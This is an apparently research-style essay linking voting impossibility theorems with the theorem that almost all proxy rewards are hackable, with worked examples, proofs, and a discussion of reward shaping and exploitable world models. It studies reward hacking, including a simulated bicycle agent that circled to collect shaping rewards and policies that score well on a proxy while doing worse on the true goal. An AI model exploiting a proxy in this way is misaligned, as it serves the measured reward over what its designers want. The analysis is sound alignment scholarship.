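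The exception does not help much, because a strategy-proof scheme must still match some mixture of unilateral and duple schemes whenever the ballots contain no ties. A fairer version, random serial dictatorship, puts the voters in a random order and lets each in turn narrow the remaining outcomes to their favourites. It is strategy-proof, but Brandl and colleagues give an example in which every voter would prefer a different lottery. Voter 1 ranks a and c joint first, then b, then d. Voter 2 ranks b and d joint first, then a, then c. The other two voters have no ties and rank the outcomes a, d, b, c and b, c, a, d. The scheme gives a and b a 5/12 chance each, and c and d 1/12 each. A coin toss between a and b would be better for all four voters, whatever utilities fit their rankings. Voter 1, for example, would have the same chance of a joint favourite and no risk of d. Brandl and colleagues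 prove that, with at least four voters and four outcomes, no extension of random dictatorship that treats voters and outcomes equally can be strategy-proof and always avoid this problem.

### Ballots that report utilities

Rankings don't show how strongly voters prefer one option to another, which is needed to choose a compromise. In the earlier example with x, y and z, both voters would choose y over the coin toss if they valued y at 0.9, and neither would if they valued y at 0.1, but their rankings would be the same. Ballots on which voters reported their utilities would distinguish the two cases.

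Choosing the outcome with the highest total reported utility is not strategy-proof, even on a scale where each voter's best outcome counts as 1 and their worst as 0. Suppose voter 1 values x at 1, y at 0.6 and z at 0, while voter 2 values y at 1, x at 0.5 and z at 0. Then y wins by 1.6 to 1.5. But voter 1 can make x win by 1.5 to 1 by reporting 0 for y.

Aanund Hylland proved in an unpublished 1980 paper that no cleverer use of voters' reported utilities works either. *Strategy-proof cardinal decision schemes* (Dutta, Peters and Sen, 2007) states the theorem for three or more outcomes and voters who each have a single favourite. Under these conditions, a scheme that turns reported utilities into a lottery is strategy-proof and unanimous if and only if it is a random dictatorship, which uses only each voter's favourite.

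A voter can gain by lying even when a rule uses a lottery to help find compromises. Take a rule for two voters and three outcomes. When the voters have different favourites and both value the third outcome at 0.5 or more, the rule picks that third outcome. If both prefer some other outcome to the third one, the rule tosses a coin between their favourites. Suppose voter 1 likes y best, x almost as much and z least, while voter 2 ranks z first, y second and x last, and values y at more than 0.5. Both voters prefer y to x, so an honest ballot from voter 1 leads to a coin toss between y and z. If voter 1 instead claims to like x best and y almost as much, the rule picks y as the compromise for certain.

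A strategy-proof scheme can still give the compromise a small probability if voters cannot be close to indifferent. Dutta and colleagues assume that any two outcomes a voter values differently are at least η apart in utility. For two voters and three outcomes, they construct a strategy-proof and unanimous scheme that gives a compromise a probability of up to η/(1 + η). With η = 0.1, that is 1/11, and voter 1 no longer gains by lying. The lie lowers the chance of z, voter 1's worst outcome, from 1/2 to 5/11, but it also lowers the chance of y, the true favourite, from 1/2 to 1/11. The remaining 5/11 goes to x, which is worth at least 0.1 less than y. As η shrinks to zero, so does the compromise's chance, and Dutta and colleagues show that any convergent sequence of such schemes approaches a random dictatorship.

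Hylland's theorem needs its unanimity condition. Suppose a scheme picks either a for certain or a coin toss between b and c, whichever is better for one fixed voter according to the utilities that voter reports. This scheme is strategy-proof, and it depends on more than the voter's ranking, since a voter who prefers b to a and a to c might want either option. But it violates unanimity, because b can't win for certain even if everyone ranks it first. The outcome also jumps from one lottery to the other as the value of a passes the midpoint between the values of b and c. *Continuity and Incentive Compatibility in Cardinal Voting Mechanisms* (Ehlers, Majumdar and colleagues, 2016) shows that strategy-proof schemes meeting a continuity condition can use only the rankings.

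The 2007 proof of Hylland's theorem has a gap. It takes the limit as one of two voters approaches indifference between the two voters' favourites, and it requires the limiting probabilities to be the same whichever voter approaches indifference. John Hegeman of Stanford noticed that this step swaps the order of two limits without justification. In an erratum to *Strategy-proof cardinal decision schemes*, Dutta, Peters and Sen (2008) could repair the proof only by adding an assumption, such as that an outcome everyone ranks last never wins.

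The theorem does not depend on that proof. Dutta and colleagues report that Hylland, and later Shasikanta Nandeibam, proved it differently, by showing that each group of voters has a fixed amount of power. A group's power is the probability that its shared favourite wins against the shared favourite of everybody else. When two separate groups join, their power adds up, so each voter has a fixed probability. *Randomized Mechanisms Beyond Expected Utility* (Brandt, 2026) still presents Hylland's theorem as an established result, along with the stronger version in which full efficiency leaves only a single dictator.

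### What a community gains and what it pays

A random dictatorship in which every voter has the same chance of being chosen is fair to voters, unlike an ordinary dictatorship. It respects unanimous wishes, and nobody needs to study the other voters to decide how to vote. But the outcome depends on chance whenever two voters have different favourites. If 99 of 100 voters put x first and y last, and the remaining voter puts y first, y still has a 1% chance of winning.

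Drawing a ballot at random also ignores second choices. Dutta and colleagues imagine 1,000 voters and 1,001 outcomes. Each voter has a different favourite, and everyone's second choice is the one outcome that nobody ranks first. Drawing a ballot never selects this outcome, although it would beat any other by 999 votes to 1 in a head-to-head vote.

Drawing a pair gives such a compromise only a small chance. A Condorcet winner, an outcome that beats every other in a majority vote, wins whenever we draw it. With m outcomes, we draw it with probability 2/m, which is about 0.2% in the example with 1,001 outcomes. *Relaxed Notions of Condorcet-Consistency and Efficiency for Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes* (Brandt, Lederer and Romen, 2022) proves that, with at least three voters and three outcomes, no strategy-proof scheme that uses rankings can guarantee a Condorcet winner a probability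 above 2/m.

They also showed that a community can't do much better than a random dictatorship by tolerating a small chance of an outcome that everyone likes less than another. If there are m outcomes and a strategy-proof scheme never gives such an outcome a probability above (1 − ε)/m, the scheme is equivalent to one that uses a random dictatorship with probability at least ε. With ten outcomes and a limit of 1%, that probability is at least 90%.

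Another approach is to make honesty the best choice only for voters with certain utilities. *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions* (Lederer, 2025) considers a scheme that picks an outcome for certain if all but k voters rank it first, and otherwise picks the first choice on a randomly drawn ballot. With 100 voters and k = 10, an outcome with 90 first places wins for certain. Suppose your second choice has 89. Your vote would make it win, so by voting for it you lose a 1% chance of your favourite but avoid a 10% chance of something you may like much less. On a scale from 0 for your worst outcome to 1 for your best, honesty is always best if you value your second choice at no more than 1/11.

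Few voters care that little about their second choice. Lederer shows that if some voters may be nearly indifferent between their top two outcomes, a scheme that is strategy-proof for them and ex post Pareto optimal cannot guarantee an outcome a probability much higher than the share of voters who rank it first. Drawing one ballot at random and choosing its top outcome already gives each outcome that probability.

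## Why is almost every proxy reward hackable?

The attic-and-bedroom proxy for the cleaning robot is unhackable only because the robot has eight policies, each of which either cleans a given room for certain or leaves it alone. An agent that can act at random has infinitely many policies. Skalse and colleagues proved that if a policy set contains an open set, any two non-trivial rewards that are unhackable with respect to each other on that policy set are equivalent on it. A useful true reward is never trivial, so an unhackable proxy must either rank all the policies as the true reward does or give them all the same return.

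The theorem assumes finitely many states, finitely many actions (at least two), and an agent that can reach every state. It assumes nothing else about where the actions lead. Skalse and colleagues write in their abstract that two rewards can be unhackable on the set of all policies only "if one of them is constant", but equivalent rewards are also unhackable. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) restates the theorem with both exceptions.

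### Mixing the best policy with the worst

The proof is short if the agent can remember its past. Suppose the true reward and the proxy are nontrivial and unhackable. Then some policy is best under both. Let π be best under the true reward and π′ best under the proxy. If they have the same true return, π′ is best under both. Otherwise π has the higher true return, so its proxy return can't be lower than that of π′, and π is best under both. By the same reasoning, some policy is worst under both.

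The agent can toss a weighted coin at the start and follow the best policy on heads and the worst on tails. As the chance of heads goes from 0 to 1, both returns rise steadily from their lowest value to their highest. Every other policy therefore has the same true return as exactly one of these mixtures, and the same proxy return as exactly one.

Suppose some policy has the same true return as a mixture of 30% the best policy and 70% the worst, and the same proxy return as a mixture of 70% the best and 30% the worst. An equal mixture of the two then has a higher true return than this policy and a lower proxy return, so the rewards are hackable. If the rewards are unhackable, the percentage of the best policy in the matching mixture must therefore be the same for both rewards, whichever policy we choose. A higher percentage means a higher return, so the two rewards rank all policies identically.

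The policies defined earlier depend only on the current state, so an agent that follows one cannot remember how a coin landed. In Skalse and colleagues' hallway example, tossing a coin between "always go left" and "always go right" means choosing a direction once and keeping to it, whereas averaging the two policies' action probabilities leads to quite different behaviour because the agent chooses again at every step.

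The two-state environment from the first section shows the difference. Action 0 leads to state 0 and action 1 to state 1, and the reward is 3 for leaving state 0, 2 for leaving state 1, 1 for staying in state 1 and 0 for staying in state 0. Always taking action 0 gives a return of 1, and always taking action 1 gives a return of 3. An agent that tosses a fair coin once and sticks to the result gets 2 on average. An agent that tosses the coin at every step visits all four state–action pairs equally often and gets 3.

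We can repair the argument by averaging visit counts instead of probabilities. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) states that the visit counts of all policies, including random ones, fill the region between those of the deterministic policies. Some policy without memory therefore has exactly the same visit counts as the single coin toss. Here, that policy stays where it is with probability 3/4, and its return is 2.

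This argument proves the result for the set of all policies. It does not cover smaller sets, because mixing in the worst policy may produce a policy outside the set, so a designer who cares only about fairly good policies needs a different proof.

### The proof for any set that contains an open set

A policy consists of |S||A| probabilities, where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. The probabilities in each state add up to 1, so only |S|(|A| − 1) of them are free. With two states and two actions, a policy is a point in a square whose coordinates are the probabilities of leaving each state. A set of policies is open if it contains a small ball around each of its points. In the square, these balls are discs. The full square isn't open, because every disc around a point on its edge extends outside the square. The set of policies that take every action with positive probability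 is the square without its edges, which is open.

Visit counts have |S|(|A| − 1) free dimensions, the same number as policies. There are |S||A| counts, but the total visits to each state must equal the probability of starting there plus the discounted arrivals, including steps that stay in the state. This gives |S| equations. We can also recover the policy from the visit counts, since the probability of an action in a state is the visit count of the pair divided by all visits to the state. This requires the agent to visit every state, which it does under any policy in an open set because such policies take every action with positive probability.

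The map from policies to visit counts is thus continuous, and no two policies in an open set have the same counts. Invariance of domain, a theorem of topology, implies that such a map between spaces of equal dimension sends open sets to open sets. We can therefore start from any policy in an open set, shift its visit counts slightly in any direction that satisfies the equations, and find a policy in the set with the new counts.

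Let f be the point that represents the visit counts of one such policy. Because return is linear in visit counts, the points with the same true return as f form a flat surface through f, which is a line in two dimensions and a plane in three. The points with the same proxy return as f form another. If the two surfaces differ, they cross at f and cut the space around it into four wedges. In one wedge, the true return is higher than at f and the proxy return is lower. Any policy there forms a reversed pair with the policy at f, so the rewards are hackable.

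We can write down a step into that wedge. Let u₁ be the arrow of length 1 that points in the direction in which the true return rises fastest, and let u₂ be the same for the proxy. Both arrows exist because neither reward is trivial. Let θ be the angle between them. A step in the direction u₁ − u₂ changes the true return at a rate proportional to

u₁ · (u₁ − u₂) = 1 − cos θ,

and the proxy return at a rate proportional to

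u₂ · (u₁ − u₂) = cos θ − 1.

Unless θ is zero, the true return rises and the proxy return falls. This includes the case where the two surfaces coincide but the arrows point in opposite directions.

So if the rewards are unhackable, the arrows must point the same way. A linear function rises in the same direction everywhere, so the proxy return equals the true return times a positive constant, plus another constant. This holds for every policy, including those far from f, so the two rewards are equivalent on the whole policy set.

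### A proxy that is safe for four policies and unsafe for the rest

The two-state environment is small enough to check by hand. Let x be the visit count for leaving state 0 and y the count for leaving state 1. The equations for the visits give counts of 1 + y − 2x for staying in state 0 and 1 + x − 2y for staying in state 1. Use the reward above as the proxy. Its return is

3x + 2y + (1 + x − 2y) = 1 + 4x.

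Let the true reward be the same except that leaving state 1 earns 1 instead of 2. The true return is then 1 + 4x − y. The table gives the returns of the four deterministic policies and of one random policy.

| Policy | x | y | True return | Proxy return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always take action 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Always stay | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Always take action 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Always switch | 1 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
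| Always leave state 1, leave state 0 one time in twenty | 0.07 | 0.54 | 0.76 | 1.29 |

Among the first four policies, the proxy ties two that the true reward separates, but it never reverses the true order. The random policy in the last row has a higher proxy return than always staying but a lower true return, so the proxy reverses the order of these two policies. In the plane of x and y, the true return rises fastest in the direction (4, −1) and the proxy return in the direction (4, 0). Because these directions differ, every open set of policies contains a reversed pair.

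### The cleaning robot again

Suppose the cleaning robot can clean each room with any probability. A policy is now a list of three probabilities, and its return is the sum of each room's reward times the probability of cleaning that room. The eight deterministic policies are the corners of a cube, and the robot can choose any point in the cube.

The true reward is still (1, 1, 1), in the order attic, bedroom, kitchen, and the proxy is (1, 1, 0). Cleaning only the attic, (1, 0, 0), has a proxy return of 1 and a true return of 1. Cleaning the kitchen for certain and the other two rooms with probability 0.45 each, (0.45, 0.45, 1), has a proxy return of 0.9 and a true return of 1.9. A robot that switched from the second policy to the first would gain 0.1 in proxy return and lose 0.9 in true return.

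A better proxy can still be hackable. The proxy (1, 1, 0.99) undervalues the kitchen by only 1%. Cleaning only the attic has a proxy return of 1, while cleaning the kitchen for certain and the attic with probability 0.005 has a proxy return of 0.995. The true returns are 1 and 1.005, so the order reverses, though the loss is tiny. Apart from (0, 0, 0), the only unhackable proxies that value rooms separately are positive multiples of (1, 1, 1).

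A random policy is a lottery over outcomes and, as with voters, a ranking of outcomes that are certain does not determine a ranking of lotteries. This is why treating similar outcomes as equal can make a proxy hackable. Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that moves along a line, where the true reward is a bell curve over positions and the proxy rounds it to a step. In a numerical version, positions A, B and C have true rewards of 0.4, 0.5 and 1, which the proxy rounds to 0, 1 and 1. The rounding reverses no comparison between single positions. But a coin toss between A and C has a true value of 0.7 and a proxy value of 0.5, so it is better than B under the true reward and worse than B under the proxy.

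### Rewards that look different and rank policies identically

The theorem allows equivalent proxies, some of which look nothing like the true reward. Designers often add rewards to guide an agent towards a distant goal, a practice called reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied which additions leave the best policies unchanged.

Careless additions to a reward can change the optimal policy for the worse. Klassen's 2016 slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, give the example of a cyclist who loses 1 point per step and gains 100 for reaching a goal. If we add a bonus of 3 for every step towards the goal, a step forward earns 2 and a step back costs 1, so going back and forth gains 1 point each time. Without discounting, the cyclist does better by doing this forever than by finishing. Jette Randløv and Preben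 Alstrøm saw something similar in 1998 when they trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, and it rode around the start in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

Ng and his co-authors' solution was to assign each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and to add

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. In the cyclist's case, the potentials might be 0, 3, 6 and 9 along the route. A step forward then earns 3 extra and a step back loses 3 extra, so going back and forth costs 2 points, as it did originally.

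Potential shaping preserves the ranking of policies because the added rewards cancel. At step t, the agent gains γᵗ⁺¹ times the potential of the next state, and at step t + 1 it loses the same amount. Only the potential of the starting state is left, with a minus sign, so every policy's return changes by the same constant, the negative of the average potential of the starting states. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) notes that Ng and his co-authors proved their result for optimal policies and observed that it extends easily to all policies. Conversely, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that if a change in the reward shifts the discounted total of every possible run from a given starting state by the same constant, the change must be potential shaping.

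In the two-state environment, suppose state 0 has potential 0, state 1 has potential 2, and γ = 0.5. Shaping adds 1 for leaving state 0, subtracts 2 for leaving state 1 and subtracts 1 for staying in state 1. The proxy in the table, with rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 0, becomes a reward of 4 for leaving state 0 and 0 for everything else. Every policy's return falls by 1, from 1 + 4x to 4x.

A trivial reward can look complicated too. Suppose leaving state 0 gives a reward of −1, leaving state 1 gives 2, staying in state 1 gives 1 and staying in state 0 gives 0. Every policy then has a return of exactly 1. This reward comes from shaping a zero reward with a potential of −2 for state 1. It is "constant" only in that all policies have the same return.

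Two rewards can be numerically close and still rank policies in opposite orders. *STARC* points out that if a reward R is multiplied by a tiny positive number ε, then εR and −εR have almost the same values, but they rank policies in reverse order.

### How rare equivalent rewards are

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) identifies all the ways two rewards can differ and still rank every policy identically in a given environment. Two of them are potential shaping and multiplication by a positive constant. If the reward can depend on the next state, we can also raise it for some next states and lower it for others, as long as the expected reward for each state and action stays the same. We can ignore this last change here because it has no effect on a reward that depends only on the state and action.

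A reward function consists of |S||A| numbers, one for each state-action pair. Potential shaping has |S| free parameters, one potential for each state, and scaling has one more. The rewards equivalent to a given non-trivial reward therefore form a set of only |S| + 1 dimensions, and the trivial rewards form a set of |S| dimensions.

| States | Actions | Dimensions of all rewards | Dimensions of equivalent rewards |
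|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 9 | 4 | 36 | 10 |
| 64 | 4 | 256 | 65 |

With two states and two actions, the equivalent rewards have three dimensions out of four, so they take up no volume, like a sheet of no thickness in a room. A proxy picked at random from any distribution spread smoothly over all rewards has zero probability of being trivial or equivalent to the true reward. Almost every proxy is hackable in exactly this sense. The gap in dimensions grows with the size of the environment. On a board of 64 squares with four moves, an equivalent reward has to satisfy 191 independent conditions.

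*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* uses an angle to express the same requirement. Each reward has a part that affects how policies compare, and two rewards rank all policies identically exactly when the angle between these parts is zero.

With one state and three actions, a policy is a lottery over three outcomes. Suppose the actions have rewards of 1, u and 0. Another reward function that also gives the best action 1 and the worst 0 is equivalent only if it gives the middle action u.

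The exception is an environment with one state and two actions. A policy is then a single probability, and any two rewards that favour the same action rank all policies the same way, so about half of all proxies are safe. The theorem still holds, but it rules out very little. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that the same thing happens on any policy set whose visit counts all lie on one line, where two non-trivial rewards rank the policies either identically or in exactly opposite orders.

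Designers do not pick proxies at random. A designer who knows the true reward can easily produce an equivalent proxy by shaping it, which is useful when the true reward is hard to learn from, as when an agent is rewarded only at the end of a long route. Shaping doesn't help a designer who needs a proxy because they can't write down the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues apply their theorem to rewards for narrow tasks. Somebody who wants a robot to wash dishes might reward it only for clean dishes, although they also care about much else. As a proxy for everything they value, this reward is almost certain to be hackable. Skalse and colleagues conclude that a reward function must either capture human values broadly or risk being hacked, so methods that don't rely on maximising a reward may be more promising. They also recommend using a learned reward as a tool for finding a policy in a safe,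 controlled setting, and checking the policy before using it. But they warn against drawing strong conclusions, because their definition of hackability is so strict.

### Policies that are nearly optimal or nearly deterministic

The theorem still applies if we exclude bad or erratic policies, which a designer might expect a competent learning algorithm never to produce. The reversed pairs therefore aren't limited to such policies. Skalse and colleagues showed this for two restricted sets of policies. One contains only the policies whose return is within some margin ε of the best. The other contains only those that, in every state, take some action with probability at least δ, for any δ below 1.

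Both sets contain an open set. If we change any deterministic policy so that it chooses an action at random with a small probability η < 1 − δ, the new policy is still nearly deterministic, and so are all policies close enough to it. (Skalse and colleagues' printed proof requires a probability larger than δ, which would make the policy almost completely random, but the argument needs a small one.) For the near-optimal set, we make the same change to an optimal deterministic policy. The return changes continuously with the policy, so a small enough η keeps the new policy and all policies close enough to it within the margin.

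In the two-state environment, switching states at every step is the best policy under both the proxy and the true reward, but the two rewards rank some nearly optimal policies in opposite orders. A policy that always leaves state 0 and leaves state 1 with probability 0.8 has a proxy return of 4.71 and a true return of 3.86. A policy that leaves state 0 with probability 0.9 and always leaves state 1 has a higher proxy return, 4.72, but a lower true return, 3.76. Both proxy returns are within 0.3 of the maximum, 5. Changing the probabilities from 0.8 and 0.9 to 0.98 and 0.99 gives another pair ranked in opposite orders, even closer to the best policy.

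An agent that fully optimised this proxy would find the truly best policy, so a proxy can be hackable even when its optimum is good. Skalse and colleagues still compare all pairs of policies because reinforcement learning often stops short of the optimum, and nobody can predict which policies it will pass through.

If we already know the best policy, we can easily construct a proxy with the right optimum by giving 0 for the actions that policy takes and −1 for all others. In the two-state environment, this means −1 for staying and 0 for leaving. Always switching is then the best policy, as it should be, but the proxy ranks the other policies in the wrong order. Always taking action 0 has a proxy return of −1.5 and always staying has −2, while their true returns are 0.5 and 1.

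### Errors in a model of the environment

A designer can also be wrong about the environment. Some agents plan using a world model, which predicts the next state after each action, and may find a plan that works well in the model but badly in reality. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines a pair of world models as exploitable, for a fixed reward, if some policy has a higher return than another in one model but a lower return in the other. This is the definition of hackability with world models in place of rewards.

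Even a small error in a world model can reverse the order of two policies. The paper describes an environment in which the agent earns 1 point for each step it spends in state 0 and can never return after moving to state 1. Suppose action 0 always keeps the agent in state 0, while action 1 has a 1% chance of moving it to state 1. In the world model, these effects are swapped, so no transition probability is wrong by more than one percentage point. With γ = 0.9, always taking action 0 has a return of 10 in reality and about 9.17 in the model, while always taking action 1 has a return of about 9.17 in reality and 10 in the model.

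The proof for rewards doesn't carry over to world models. It relied on a single space of visit counts in which both returns are linear, but the same policy has different visit counts in different models. The authors therefore worked with the probabilities that make up the policy. As a function of these probabilities, the return is a ratio of two polynomials. In the two-state environment, if p is the probability of leaving state 0 and q that of leaving state 1, the proxy return in the table is

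1 + 4p(1 + 2q) / (1 + p + q).

This function isn't linear, so its gradient, the direction in which the return rises fastest, can change from one policy to another. But if the gradients of the two returns at a given policy are both nonzero and point in different directions, the step u₁ − u₂ from the earlier proof again raises one return and lowers the other. A short enough step stays inside an open set, so it gives a reversed pair.

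The harder case is when the gradients point the same way throughout a small open set, because the policy set may also contain policies far away from it. With linear returns, gradients that point the same way in one place do so everywhere. Ratios of polynomials have nearly the same property. If their gradients are parallel throughout the open set, they are parallel at every policy that takes all actions with positive probability. Neither gradient is zero at any such policy, because the returns are not trivial. The gradients can't switch from the same direction to opposite directions without one of them passing through zero, so they point the same way at all these policies.

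We still need to show that two policies with the same return in one model also have the same return in the other. Within a single model, the visit counts of the policies with a given return form a flat slice of a convex region, so we can move between any two of them without leaving the slice. The return in the first model is constant along this path, and so is the return in the second, because the gradients of the two returns are parallel. The second return therefore depends only on the first and rises whenever the first does, so the two models rank the policies identically. By continuity, the same holds for policies that never take some actions.

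The general theorem is that if a policy set contains an open set, any two returns that are non-trivial and not equivalent on it rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. An imperfect world model is therefore exploitable unless it ranks all policies exactly as reality does or ranks them all equally. As with rewards, restricting the agent to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't help. Applied to two rewards in one environment, the theorem reproduces Skalse and colleagues' result. The proof allows each return to have its own reward and model, so it also covers an agent whose reward and model are both wrong.

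Any reversal caused by a wrong world model could also have been caused by a wrong reward. Suppose π is better than π′ in reality but worse in the model. If the reward for each state and action is its visit count under π′ minus its visit count under π, both measured in the real environment, then π′ has the higher return there, so this reward and the true one form a hackable pair. But a wrong reward can also cause reversals that a wrong world model cannot. If one reward function rewards only action 1 and another only action 2, whatever the state, they disagree about which action an agent should always take. No error in the world model could cause this disagreement, because the return of a policy that always takes the same action does not depend on which states it visits.

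## Can one theorem be translated into the other?

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that the proof of the proxy theorem no longer works when reward functions are replaced with world models. Voting differs from reward design more than world models do, so the resemblance between the two impossibility theorems is only weak evidence that one is a version of the other.

Neither theorem can be translated into the other just by renaming its terms, because they hold different things fixed and define failure differently. But both depend on reversals between two rankings, and in the smallest interesting case they concern the same lotteries.

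| | Voting theorem | Proxy theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Held fixed | The voting rule and its possible outcomes | The environment, the policy set, the true reward and the proxy |
| Ranges over all cases | Every voter's true ranking, every false ballot, every set of ballots from the others | Every pair of policies in the set |
| Failure | In some case, a voter gets a better outcome by misreporting | The two rewards rank some pair of policies in opposite orders |
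| Variety needed | At least three possible outcomes and every ranking | An open set of policies |
| What survives | Dictatorships | Equivalent proxies and trivial ones |

### Who has drawn the parallel

The only text that seems to compare the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem with reward hacking explicitly is *An agent thinks about the formal limits of making AI systems safe* (2026), an informal blog post apparently written by an AI agent. It pairs known ways around the voting theorem with possible remedies for reward hacking. Limits on voters' preferences correspond to limits on what an AI system can do, and random dictatorship corresponds to the use of several models. The post suggests only tentatively that tools for inspecting a model's inner workings might play a role similar to that of payments.

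The post contains no proofs, and parts of it are wrong. The voting theorem implies only that strategic voting can sometimes improve a voter's outcome, not that it always can, as the post claims. The post also attributes the strategy-proofness of random dictatorship to unpredictability, but voters can manipulate plurality with random tie-breaking, which is also unpredictable. It ends with a plan to look for formal impossibility results about alignment, but doesn't mention the theorem that Skalse and colleagues had proved four years earlier.

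At least two papers formally apply the voting theorem to reward learning, with people who report their preferences as the voters. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020) applies Gibbard's theorem to a robot that learns what several people want from their demonstrations. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) turns a training algorithm that learns from several people's reports into a voting rule. If the algorithm were strategy-proof and good enough, this rule would contradict the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. Neither paper uses the theorem to compare a proxy with a true reward, and nobody else seems to have done so formally. The arguments below are therefore new, except those with a cited source.

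### A theorem about voters and a single agent

The obvious translation, which treats the agent as the voter and the reward function as the voting rule, fails because the proxy theorem concerns a single agent and the voting theorem is trivial when there is only one voter.

With three outcomes, a single voter can submit six different ballots, so there are 3⁶ = 729 possible rules. A strategy-proof rule must always give the voter the best outcome that any ballot could produce, so it is completely determined by the set of outcomes that can win. There are seven such sets, and therefore seven strategy-proof rules. Under each, the voter gets their favourite among the possible outcomes, which makes them a dictator by definition. The theorem holds, but only because strategy-proofness and dictatorship are the same property here. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* has a lower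 bound that also becomes trivial with one person. With k people giving feedback, the worst-case expected shortfall of a strategy-proof algorithm is at least (k − 1)/k, which is 1/2 for two people and 0 for one.

Adding the designer as a second voter doesn't make the translation work. Suppose the designer and the agent both have preferences over policies, and training returns the agent's favourite. The agent is then a dictator, so the procedure is strategy-proof, as the theorem allows. Voting theorists try to avoid dictators, but in reward design an agent that fully optimises a proxy is already one, because it gets the policy it ranks highest in its set.

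In an election, the voters' preferences are given and the designer chooses the rule that combines them. In reward design, the rule is fixed because the agent pursues its proxy, so the designer instead chooses the dictator's preferences. This is also why the exceptions to the two theorems differ so much in value. A dictator is a bad exception because everyone else's preferences stop mattering, while an equivalent proxy is what the designer wanted. The voting theorem rules out the kind of rule people hoped for, whereas the proxy theorem rules out easier substitutes for an equivalent proxy.

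A better translation makes the designer the only voter. The true reward is the designer's real ranking of policies, the proxy is the ballot, and training is a voting rule that returns the best policy according to the ballot. Suppose the owner of the cleaning robot values the three rooms at (1, 1, 1) but submits the attic-only ballot (1, 0, 0). The robot may then clean only the attic, for a true return of 1. An honest ballot would have produced a clean house and a return of 3, and no false ballot can do better.

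This rule is strategy-proof, but it doesn't protect the owner from a bad proxy. Voters submit false ballots because they expect to gain, and strategy-proofness ensures that they can't. The owner misreports because they can't write down what they want, and the proxy fails when it harms them.

### Final results and whole rankings

Even with the roles matched in this way, the two theorems use different standards of failure. Strategy-proofness concerns only the outcome a voter ends up with. The closest equivalent for rewards would be that the policy with the highest proxy return also has the highest true return.

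Many proxies meet this condition. If an agent has one state and three actions, and we draw the three proxy rewards independently from the same continuous distribution, the proxy has a 1/3 chance of favouring the right action but zero chance of being unhackable. So the proxy theorem would be false if only the optimum mattered. Skalse and colleagues require much more, because they compare every pair of policies.

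Their condition is also symmetric, so if one reward is hackable as a proxy for another, the second is hackable as a proxy for the first. Manipulation isn't symmetric. In the plurality example with alphabetical tie-breaking, a voter whose true ranking was c, b, a gained by putting b first. A voter whose true ranking was b, c, a would lose by putting c first, since a would win instead of b.

Skalse and colleagues regard this symmetry as the main weakness of their definition. A pair of policies that the proxy ranks wrongly counts against it even if the agent would never discover the truly better policy. They give the example of an agent learning to wash dishes, which is very unlikely to discover how to solve climate change. Policies that score badly on the proxy and well on the true reward matter mostly when they are simple, because an agent could find them early in training, which could lead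 its designers to trust the proxy.

### Reversals in opposite roles

The strongest formal link between the theorems is the strict reversal, in which one ranking puts x above y and another puts y above x. By the reversal condition, changing one ballot can change the winner under a strategy-proof rule only if the old and new ballots rank the two winners in opposite orders. A proxy reward is hackable if it and the true reward rank even one pair of policies in opposite orders.

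Suppose a person reports one of several rewards, every pair of which is unhackable, and a strategy-proof rule chooses a policy based on the report. Let π be the policy for report R and π′ the policy for report R′. Strategy-proofness requires π to be at least as good as π′ under R, and π′ to be at least as good as π under R′. The comparisons can't both be strict, because R and R′ would then be hackable. So if changing the report from R to R′ changes the policy, at least one of the two rewards must give both policies the same return.

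The cleaning robot's rewards (1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 0) are an unhackable pair on its eight deterministic policies. A strategy-proof rule could return "clean everything" when the first is reported and "clean the attic and bedroom" when the second is, but only because the second reward gives those two policies the same value. If neither reward had any ties, the rule would have to return the same policy for both.

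The theorems also need a similar amount of variety. The voting theorem needs three outcomes. The proxy theorem needs two dimensions before it rules out much, and an agent with one state has two when it has three actions, since m actions give it m − 1 free probabilities. Two strict preferences over two outcomes either agree completely or disagree completely, but over three outcomes they can agree about one pair and disagree about another. In the voting proof, this lets us use a third outcome to show that a voter would gain by lying. In the proxy proof, it means that two returns can rise fastest in directions that are neither the same nor opposite.

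The number three is partly a coincidence, however, because the proxy theorem applies in full to an agent with two states and only two actions in each, which also has two free probabilities. The voting theorem requires many possible preferences, whereas the proxy theorem holds two rewards fixed and requires many possible behaviours.

In both theorems, a condition on every pair leaves very few possibilities. With two voters and three outcomes, there are 36 combinations of ballots and so 3³⁶, or about 1.5 × 10¹⁷, voting rules. Only 17 are strategy-proof. Three always return one fixed outcome, twelve choose between two fixed outcomes, and two are dictatorships over all three. Infinitely many proxies are unhackable, but they form a set of zero volume among all rewards.

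The proofs have little in common. The voting proof relies on the menus of outcomes that one voter's ballots leave available to another, and it does not use numbers. The proxy proof depends on the return being linear in visit counts.

### One state and three actions

The two subjects can be connected through an agent with one state and three actions, a, b and c. A policy is then a lottery over three outcomes, like the result of a voting scheme that uses chance. Its return is its expected reward multiplied by 1/(1 − γ), so policies can be compared by expected reward alone.

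Suppose actions a, b and c have true rewards of 3, 2 and 0 and proxy rewards of 3, 1 and 0. Both rewards rank a above b and b above c. A coin toss between a and c is worth 1.5 under either reward, while b is worth 2 under the true reward and 1 under the proxy. Switching from b to the coin toss therefore raises expected proxy reward by 0.5 and lowers expected true reward by 0.5, so the pair is hackable.

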